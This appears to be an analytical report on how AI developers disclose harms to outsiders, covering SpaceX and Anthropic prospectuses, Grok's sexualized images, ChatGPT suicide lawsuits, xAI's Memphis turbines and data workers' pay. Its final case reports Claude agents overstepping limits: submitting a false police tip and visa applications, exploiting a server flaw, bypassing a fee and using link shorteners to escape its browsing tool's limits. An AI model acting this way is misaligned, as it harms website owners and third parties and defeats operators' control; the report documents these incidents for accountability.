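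A second passage covers "Spicy" and "Unhinged", two Grok modes that SpaceX designed to be less restrained. SpaceX wrote that they carry heightened risks, and listed damage to its reputation first, ahead of nonconsensual or exploitative images. This is more candid than a general warning about misuse because it connects the danger to a feature SpaceX chose to offer. An investor could ask what the feature earns and whether that justifies the risks. A woman depicted in an image would learn that the company knew of the danger, which might help her in court.

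SpaceX also wrote that regulators' inquiries could cause it to lose access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past". Companies have a legal reason to disclose that a risk has already materialized. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Alphabet to go ahead because the company had described a privacy risk as hypothetical when, according to the shareholders, it already knew of a serious flaw. This legal principle leads companies to disclose some facts about harm, but they can follow it by disclosing their own losses. SpaceX disclosed that it had lost access to markets but did not say what had happened to the people whose complaints led to the loss.

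SpaceX wrote quite differently about rockets, warning that accidents could cause injury, death and environmental damage, that its vehicles will fly over populated land for extended periods, and that its precautions may not protect the public from explosions and falling debris. This passage also ends with losses to the company, but first it describes how bystanders could get hurt. A company can evidently meet the financial materiality test and still explain how its activities could harm outsiders.

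SpaceX's financial statements show that it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, some of which could stem from complaints about Grok's sexualized images, according to WIRED. In its first quarterly report as a listed company, SpaceX reported $354 million for probable losses that it could estimate (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes legal costs from several kinds of dispute, including ones over privacy and patents.

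The first total was 2.8% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, but neither total measures the harm from the images. Outsiders can't tell how much of the money relates to the images, or whether the total fell because SpaceX had paid some claims or because it expected to pay less. The reserve also includes nothing for victims who never sue or whose lawsuits the company expects to defeat.

SpaceX's original filing did not mention climate change, and the company later added water scarcity as a risk, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. The June 1 amendment lists drought and "competition for local water resources" among the factors that could limit cooling at its data centers. SpaceX describes this competition as a threat to its own supply, although in a dry area the data center is the new competitor for residents' water.

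SpaceX disclosed that it relies significantly on gas turbines to power its data centers. It said that expanding them depends on affordable gas, a supply of turbines, and rules that continue to permit this use of gas. In this passage, SpaceX treats a limit on pollution as a business risk and doesn't mention how the exhaust affects people who live nearby. Elsewhere in the document, it noted that it needs air quality permits for permanent turbines and generators.

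The most formal complaint from investors was about other omissions. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC in June that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. According to Bloomberg Government, the letter concerned the departure of most of xAI's co-founders and whether the company's assets had lost value, both of which fit the financial test. In May, a separate group of non-profits had warned that xAI's safety record could become a liability for SpaceX's investors, presenting harm to people as a risk to shareholders.

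### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, above its target range, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. The sale, which included some shares sold by existing holders, raised $81.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

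Risk factors fill 93 pages of Anthropic's filing, or 28% of it. SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the difference comes from Anthropic's greater attention to danger from AI. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes passages from Anthropic's filing that describe possible effects on mental health and children.

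The table sorts the main passages by the harm that each one describes.

| Subject | What Anthropic wrote | Harm described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity | To people | CBS News |
| Rapid progress | Models may develop too fast for adequate safeguards, leading to safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation | Mostly to the business | Boston 25 News |
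| Mental health | The effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behavior are not fully understood | To people, as an open question | The New Republic |
| Children | Minors may be more susceptible to harmful content | To people | The New Republic |
| Labor | Its brand faces scrutiny over perceived impacts, including those on labor | To the business | Raimonde |
| Data centers | Their development has caused controversy and regulatory scrutiny over land, water and the environment | To the business | Raimonde |
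| Climate | Higher temperatures may raise the cost of cooling equipment | To the business | Raimonde |
| Lost work | Economic disruption may be greater than with earlier technologies | To the economy as a whole | Hindustan Times |

Anthropic was most direct about harm to its users and to humanity as a whole. Its passages on labor and data centers mentioned scrutiny and controversy without saying whether the objections were justified, and the labor passage used the word "perceived." "Labor" could mean Anthropic's own employees, data workers or people who lose their jobs.

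Anthropic warned that climate change may raise its costs, because cooling takes more power and water in hotter weather. Critics usually raise the opposite concern, that data centers worsen climate change by using so much power. That can also be true, but investors don't need it to value the shares.

After its sentence on economic disruption, Anthropic said that in response it maintains the Economic Index, builds models to predict AI's effects, and has committed $200 million to work with governments on studying economic change. Hindustan Times also lists taxes on AI among the risks that Anthropic described. A tax that paid for retraining might help people who had lost work, but it would be a cost to shareholders.

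Even the statements about users contain few facts for judging the danger. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers had published figures on how often conversations with Claude could distort a user's view of reality, but the passage on mental health states only that the effects are not fully understood. That wording is accurate and may well be enough for investors, though a parent or a doctor would learn more from the research paper.

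One passage in Anthropic's prospectus gives the number of outsiders at risk. It describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool in 2025 to try to break into about 30 organizations, and succeeded in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic had already announced the attack in November 2025, so the prospectus confirmed to investors what was already public.

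The most useful disclosure to people who might be harmed may be about insurance. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors therefore face the risk that a single disaster could bankrupt the company, and victims could win in court and still go largely unpaid.

Readers disagree about how frank these disclosures are. Many news reports treated the warnings about humanity's survival as extraordinary for a company selling shares. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger. He noted that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. The number of pages doesn't show how frank the company is, because companies repeat themselves in risk factors and include many routine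 warnings, such as those about chip supplies, cloud contracts and regulation, which would be there even if Claude had never harmed anyone.

Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity, according to the prospectus passage that Hindustan Times quotes. SpaceX powers its data centers in large part with gas turbines. The passage on turbines in SpaceX's prospectus covers their supply and permits, and the passage in Anthropic's covers public controversy over data centers in general. Neither passage would tell a resident near one of those sites how much of the exhaust came from running Claude.

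### What a public benefit corporation owes its stockholders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors, unlike SpaceX's, must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes this duty from the revised prospectus. The people whom the company's conduct affects are much the same as those exposed to third-party harm, including data workers and residents near data centers.

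Anthropic's stated benefit is broader and doesn't refer to particular groups. According to Willison (2026), its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". He found the text in documents that another researcher had obtained from the state. He notes that public benefit corporations, unlike non-profits in the United States, don't have to file public documents with the tax authority every year.

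Delaware law does require a report, though. At least once every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must contain:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the benefit and those interests
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
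- factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company has met its objectives
- an assessment of its success

On paper, this comes closer to impact materiality than anything else in US corporate law that applies to these developers. A board that took it literally would have to decide who is materially affected, set an objective for each group and report results, which might include what data workers earn or how often Claude fails a user in crisis.

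The law lets the board choose both the objectives and the standards for measuring success. A company could measure its success by its spending on safety research and still produce a statement that looked complete. It must give the statement to its stockholders, but not to the affected people or the public. Delaware law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or use an independent standard, though the company's certificate or bylaws may.

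Affected people can't enforce the balancing requirement either, because Delaware law gives them no claim against the directors on the basis of their interests. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A content moderator almost certainly couldn't meet that threshold, although a pension fund easily could.

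Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a statement. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, so it should have given its private stockholders at least two by now. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, and its first statement is due by October 2027. Anthropic's next statement will go to far more people now that anyone can buy its shares, so it will be hard to keep private even if the company doesn't post it.

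Anthropic's public benefit status may affect what it does, regardless of what it reports. Anthropic warned investors that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at shareholders' expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board, which has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These arrangements give directors room to protect outsiders but don't let outsiders check whether they have done so.

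### Annual reports across the market

Unlike SpaceX and Anthropic, most companies that write about AI in their filings use it but don't build it. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. They paid increasing attention to wider dangers such as fraud and cyberattacks, but many described risks in general terms or gave little detail about what they were doing about them.

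A rise like that can happen without investors learning much. Once a few large companies have added a paragraph about AI, lawyers at other companies have good reason to recommend a similar one, because it costs almost nothing and may help in a lawsuit. Allmendinger and colleagues' finding about Alphabet also suggests that investors may learn little from such warnings. The company's annual reports warned of the general type of harm in the Gemini incident both before and after it happened.

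OpenAI has not yet had to write a prospectus, though The Business Times reports that it may list its shares as early as 2027. Anthropic's first annual report should be out by the end of March 2027. Readers can then compare its risk factors with the October version and see whether any incident in between changed the wording.

### Whether informing investors protects everyone else

Defenders of investor disclosure argue that it protects the public indirectly, by making harm expensive for companies. A company that must warn investors about a danger has to find out about it first, and its executives then know they will look negligent if they do nothing. If the company hides the danger and the share price falls when the truth comes out, shareholders can sue. Investors who see the risk early can demand changes or refuse to buy.

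Meta's experience with child safety supports part of this argument, because harm to people outside the company became a very large cost to shareholders. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children on its platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Activist shareholders had foreseen this cost and had tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings.

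But Meta resisted them throughout, and children went on using its products. The cost eventually came from legal claims over the harm, not from the shareholders' warnings. Shareholder lawsuits are also limited because any compensation goes to investors who lost money on their shares. If an AI company hid a danger to teenagers, investors who overpaid for its stock could recover their losses in such a case, but the teenagers' families would have to bring their own lawsuits.

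Anthropic's offering challenges the theory that warnings restrain companies by lowering their share price. Investors asked for several times as many shares as were on sale, and paid more than the planned range, after reading that the company's technology might endanger humanity. They may have thought the risk was small, or already known about it and allowed for it in the price. They may also have reasoned that a catastrophe would harm them just as much if they didn't own the shares.

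Limited liability further weakens share prices as a signal of harm. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so a disaster ten times worse than one that would destroy the company costs them nothing extra as owners. The sale valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. Damage beyond what the company owns would fall on victims, insurers and governments. Share prices therefore barely reflect harms that are small next to the company's revenue, and can't fully reflect harms that exceed its value.

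Another argument is that harm to outsiders can be financially important to investors even when it costs the responsible company nothing. Large pension and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company. If one company harms the others, such a fund loses on one holding what it gains on another, so it should want each company to count damage that doesn't appear in its own accounts. The law professor Madison Condon developed this argument for climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020).

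Whether a diversified investor has a financial reason to object to a company's pollution depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including an AI developer that saves $100 million by running its turbines without pollution controls. The exhaust does $150 million of damage, so society is $50 million worse off. If $120 million of that damage falls on other listed companies, through staff absences and higher insurance costs, the fund loses 5% of the net $20 million, or $1 million, and has a financial reason to object. If those companies bear only $30 million and residents bear the rest through ill health, the fund gains $3.5 million.

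The argument is even weaker when applied to job losses. When a company replaces employees with AI, their lost wages become savings for the employer and revenue for the developer, and a diversified fund owns part of both. The fund's interest could directly conflict with the workers', at least until unemployment grew large enough to reduce spending across the economy. Data workers' pay creates the same conflict on a smaller scale, because higher wages at a supplier would reduce profits that the fund shares.

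Diversified investors also have little power over the two newly listed developers. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and public shareholders have the rest. SpaceX told investors that Elon Musk would be able to decide matters that require shareholder approval. A fund that wanted either company to report on the people it affects could ask, or sell its shares, but it couldn't outvote Anthropic's co-founders or Musk.

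Some investors want the information anyway. Blaine Townsend of Bailard, a wealth and asset management firm, told Raimonde that the industry should provide "a real accounting of environmental and social externalities" and not only risk factors that protect companies from lawsuits. His firm checks AI companies' disclosures for energy demand, water use, and whether their data centers are in communities that already suffer from pollution. If enough investors agreed, companies might have to disclose some of these figures under the Supreme Court's test, because a reasonable shareholder would then consider them important. A company could reply that Townsend's firm holds a minority view, and courts have usually looked for a connection to financial value.

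Investors can price only what they know about. Alphabet's annual reports did not mention the Turkish news outlets' loss of traffic, so a diversified fund could not have used the reports to work out whether the loss hurt its other holdings. Shareholders could have asked about it at an annual meeting only if a journalist or the outlets had already made it public.

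## Cases in which harm became public by another route

Outsiders drew public attention to four of the best-documented third-party harms from frontier AI: sexual images people made with Grok, deaths that families blame on ChatGPT, exhaust from xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, and the pay and injuries of data workers. Anthropic itself published a fifth, cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken.

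| Case | People harmed | Developer's earlier safety documents | Who made it public | What the developer then disclosed | What it disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made with Grok | An unknown number of women, men and children, in 1.8 to 3 million images | A filter for child abuse material, but no tests on photos of real people | Users of X, reporters and researchers, within days | New restrictions, but no count | That Grok had made naked images of children |
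| Deaths and crises after ChatGPT use | Users and relatives in at least 16 lawsuits | A short discussion of emotional reliance | Families and their lawyers, months after the deaths | Weaknesses in long chats, then estimates of users in distress | That ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death |
| Gas turbines in Memphis | Nearby residents; no count of illnesses | Nothing | Residents and environmental lawyers, within months | Figures in a permit application | That it needed a permit earlier |
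| Data workers | No total | Almost nothing | Workers, journalists and unions, often years later | Brief replies to reporters | Some pay figures, and who was responsible |
| Claude's actions on websites | Several public bodies; no reported injuries | Reports on earlier break-ins by its models | Anthropic, 83 days after the false police tip | Four types of behavior, without names | That the impact was more than minimal |

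### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs. Grok posted the results from its own X account, where anyone could see them. Requests multiplied after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

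Estimates of how many of these images were sexual vary with the method. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, found that 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period were sexualized, and estimated a total of about 3 million. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined another 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

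Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, produced a far lower estimate. It identified about one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute on December 31, according to Indicator. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's total works out to 190 sexualized images per minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and looked only at the images it could observe. It was also trying to count only nonconsensual images, which are harder to identify because software can recognize a swimsuit but usually can't tell whether the person pictured agreed to be shown in one.

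None of these figures is the number of victims. The Center's definition of a sexualized image covers pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would include Musk's picture of himself and similar pictures of people who don't exist. One woman could also appear in hundreds of images.

The figure for children is the least certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, and mistakes about age add further uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher share, 2% of images, but that includes non-sexual images and covers everyone Google's Gemini model classified as appearing 18 or younger.

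Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). His statement doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, because images in which Grok put a child in a bikini don't count as naked. It also doesn't address most of the complaints.

xAI's safety documents gave little warning. Its risk management framework of August 2025 dealt with malicious use, mainly for biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and with loss of control. The model card for Grok 4, from the same month, mentioned a filter against requests for child sexual abuse material but reported no test of whether Grok would undress a real person in a photograph. xAI's acceptable use policy did ban pornographic depictions of real people. The company had therefore foreseen the harm, but it dealt with it in a rule for users and not in a test of its product.

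The images became public almost at once. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, covered them on January 3 and quoted a post from Grok's account that read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Grok's account posts text that the model generates, so the statement may not have come from anyone at xAI, although several outlets treated it as an admission by the company. According to TechSpot (2026), an X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

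X limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users on January 8. About a week later it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. X had all of the images but did not publish a count, so the Times had to get its total from an outside analytics firm. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

The January restrictions also made the harm harder to measure. They did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. Reuters found in February that Grok would still sexualize people even when reporters told it that those people had not consented,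 and NBC News found new public examples in April. These findings show that the problem continued, but not whether or by how much it had shrunk. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X had blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on such images.

### Deaths and crises after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Megan Garcia had already brought a similar lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, but the Raine lawsuit made ChatGPT's handling of suicidal users a public issue.

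The complaint included the developer's own safety data on one user, a type of evidence that no system card had included. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, according to Orlins's account of the complaint in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. It flagged 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family argues that OpenAI could therefore see the danger and let the conversations continue. They also allege that the company had technology to stop a conversation and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

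OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o, the model Raine used, in August 2024. The card briefly discussed the possibility that users might come to rely on the model emotionally, which OpenAI treated as a question for further study. OpenAI did not disclose in the card that it scored individual messages for signs of self-harm, how often it found them, or what it did next.

ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did, according to Orlins, but some of those mentions may have been advice to call a crisis line. OpenAI said in its November 2025 response that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both counts can be correct, and neither establishes how the chatbot affected him. The family's more serious allegation is about particular replies, including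 ones that encouraged him to hide his plans from his family.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the full chat history supports its account. It also argues that he broke its terms of use by using ChatGPT under 18 without his parents' consent. His history is relevant to whether he would have died anyway. The consent argument is a weaker defense of the product, because the company could have expected some teenagers to ignore the terms. Outsiders can't check either side's account against the conversations, because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

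On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The timing suggests that the lawsuit pushed the company to disclose more, though OpenAI may already have been preparing the figures.

More lawsuits have followed. Seven families or users sued in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that led to psychiatric hospital care, by Orlins's count. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases under one judge, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August the judge appointed lead lawyers for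 the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports, so the cases were still at an early stage a year after the Raines sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court and Soelberg's sued in federal court, where OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case. The judge refused in April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He reasoned that a chatbot might encourage delusions in a way that led to a killing but not to the user's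 suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress would not have counted Adams, because she had no part in the conversations.

Lawsuits can't show how many people have died after using a chatbot. To sue, a family has to find the conversations, suspect that they contributed to the death, and have the money or a lawyer to go to court. Some families who do sue may be wrong about the cause. A lawsuit lets the family demand the company's internal records, but much of their content may stay sealed if the case settles.

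### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis in 2024. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with many industrial polluters nearby. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde.

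The turbines ran for about a year without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department considered equipment on site for less than 364 days to be temporary and said it did not need a permit. xAI said it was complying with all applicable laws. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit that represents local groups, argued that the federal Clean Air Act had no such exemption for turbines of this size.

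The dispute began over the number of turbines. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The law center then hired a pilot to photograph the site, and the pictures showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running and the others were in storage. In April, the law center went back with a thermal camera and found heat coming from 33 of them.

Estimates of the pollution differ even more, because they measure different things.

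| Evidence | Finding | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The law center's calculation for 35 turbines | 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year | What the turbines could emit, not a measurement |
| The county's permit for 15 turbines, July 2025 | No more than 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year | A legal limit that assumes working pollution controls |
| Air tests for the city, June 2025 | No dangerous levels of the pollutants tested | Two days of tests, without ozone |
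| Satellite data, University of Tennessee, 2025 | Peak nitrogen dioxide up 79% next to the site and 9% in Boxtown | Peaks, not averages, and not readings at ground level |

The permit limit is 14 to 23 times lower than the law center's estimate, but both could be accurate, because the permit covers fewer than half as many turbines and requires equipment to clean their exhaust. The limit is not evidence of what residents breathed in the year before. The city's tests and the satellite data are also compatible, because peak pollution can rise sharply while pollution on two days in June is still low, depending on the wind.

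Residents' own evidence is mostly testimony. At a public hearing in April 2025, people with asthma described a smell of gas and trouble breathing. They know when their symptoms got worse, but one patient's history can't show whether the cause was exhaust from xAI's turbines, a refinery or a highway. Identifying the cause would require health records from before and after the turbines arrived, and air monitors in the neighborhood from the start. Neither xAI nor the county had set up such monitors when the turbines started running.

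The civil rights organization NAACP notified xAI in June 2025 that it intended to sue, and the county issued the permit two weeks later. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a new rule on gas turbines, which the law center reads as confirming that temporary turbines need permits. By then xAI was also running turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and in February the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue over those too.

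Neither xAI's safety framework nor its model cards mentioned the turbines. xAI's most useful document was its permit application, which had to state the number of turbines and their expected emissions. Air pollution law requires such applications from any large source, in any industry. The county's exemption for temporary equipment delayed that disclosure until most of the first year's pollution had happened.

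### Data workers' pay and injuries

Billy Perrigo's 2023 investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, gave the first detailed account of the people who made ChatGPT less toxic. It drew on internal documents and interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company. The workers began reading and labeling descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide in late 2021 so that OpenAI could train a filter for such content. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. One worker described recurring visions after reading an account of child abuse.

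Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and that it offered counseling. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. The companies disputed some of the article's numbers but not the nature of the work. The article appeared when ChatGPT was already famous, almost a year after the work had ended.

The strongest medical evidence concerns people who moderated Facebook posts for Meta through the same contractor. In court filings from December 2024, a Kenyan psychiatrist reported diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them, and he rated it severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. He examined them for a lawsuit, without a comparison group, and people with worse symptoms may have been more likely to sue. Meta declined to discuss the medical reports but said it requires contractors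 to provide counseling and to pay above the local industry standard. These workers moderated a social network rather than training a chatbot, but the material was similar, and many still had severe symptoms a year or more after leaving.

Conditions for data workers in rich countries are different but not always good. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* in 2025. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The results can't be generalized to the whole workforce, because there is no list of data workers from which to draw a random sample, and a union may hear most from people with complaints.

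In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and edited answers from Google's AI products. GlobalLogic's direct employees earned $28 to $32 an hour, while workers hired through a subcontractor earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google said that the employers were responsible for working conditions and that it audits its suppliers. Google's release reports did not include these pay rates, although Google scored highest of the frontier developers on labor in the count by Reuel and colleagues.

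Developers' replies share the argument that the contractor is the employer. This is usually correct in law, but it is a poor reason for silence, because the developer chooses the contractor, agrees the price and decides what material the workers will see. OpenAI knew it was paying Sama $12.50 an hour and could have published that figure without asking Sama for anything.

Workers often can't speak publicly because contractors commonly make them sign confidentiality agreements, and some workers never learn which developer will use their labels. Psychological injury also tends to appear slowly. For these reasons, the public evidence consists of a few investigations and small surveys, most of them about work that had already ended.

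### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described several cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal use. It grouped them into four types in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026):

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
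- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own browsing tool

The best-known case is a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. On July 18, Claude filled in the form there, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

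Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide did little damage because the site marked it as spam and investigators never received it. Police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them where to look (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). If investigators had received the tip, it could have wasted their time, given a grieving family false hope or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

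Anthropic discovered its model's false homicide tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another 9 to report it. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would have shortened only the 9 days. To shorten the 72, Anthropic would have needed to check what its models were sending to other people's websites.

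Anthropic had reason to check its models' actions, because on July 30 it reported that they had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. It found those incidents by reviewing test transcripts, but the false homicide tip came from a different process. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another Claude agent filed one visa application on the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. The department had processed none of them when they came to light.

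Anthropic considered the impact of all these cases minimal. A White House task force called them unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). Anthropic was describing the damage and the task force the conduct, which matters to a website's owner even when the damage is small, because the next form might not go to spam.

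Anthropic notified each government agency involved but did not name any organization in its report. It said that names could expose weaknesses in the organizations' systems and that the organizations had asked not to be named. That explanation is a good reason to withhold details of a software flaw until it is fixed, but it is less convincing for a web form that anyone can fill in. The police named themselves in a statement the same day. Axios revealed another case, in which Claude bypassed a fee to get totals of registered voters in Georgia, and Anthropic then confirmed it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Anthropic added that Claude had not reached the registration system or any individual voter's record.

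Despite the gaps in Anthropic's report, people outside the company would probably never have learned of the false tip without it. The police had the tip in their records for almost three months and had no reason to think that an AI model had written it. The other four harms left victims, photographs or exhaust that outsiders could find. When an AI agent fills in a form or reads a file, often only the developer's logs connect the action to the model.

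Anthropic's disclosure was also easier to make, because nobody had died, no one had sued over the tip, and the company could present the report as part of its research on how models behave. OpenAI would take a much greater legal risk if it published an account of a user's death while the family was suing. Anthropic's report is good evidence that a developer can voluntarily disclose small incidents, but it gives little reason to expect that the developer would disclose a large one.

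### What incident databases can and can't measure

Two public databases collect cases like these. People submit links to news articles and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those that describe the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news and summarize each one.

A harm appears in either database only if someone notices it and connects it to AI, a journalist or researcher writes about it, and the database picks up the article. If Anthropic had not reviewed its records, no one would have noticed the false tip and connected it to AI. Most confidential work by data workers does not get written about.

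The number of entries therefore depends on publicity as well as on harm. Suppose chatbots contribute to 1,000 psychiatric crises in a year and reporters cover 1 in 200 of them, while AI agents damage 50 companies' systems and reporters cover 1 in 2. A database would contain 5 crises and 25 damaged companies, and the rarer harm would look five times as common. Publicity can also distort trends. If reporters began covering 1 in 100 of the crises, the number of entries for them would double even if the number of crises stayed the same.

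Coverage varies widely between incidents. The AI Incident Database has 16 reports on an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 compromised a company's systems during a test, but only one on several chatbots that endorsed suicide as an option for a user who was venting. Anthropic had itself announced break-ins like the one during the test. A developer that publishes its incidents will therefore tend to have a longer record than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by their number of entries penalizes the more open ones.

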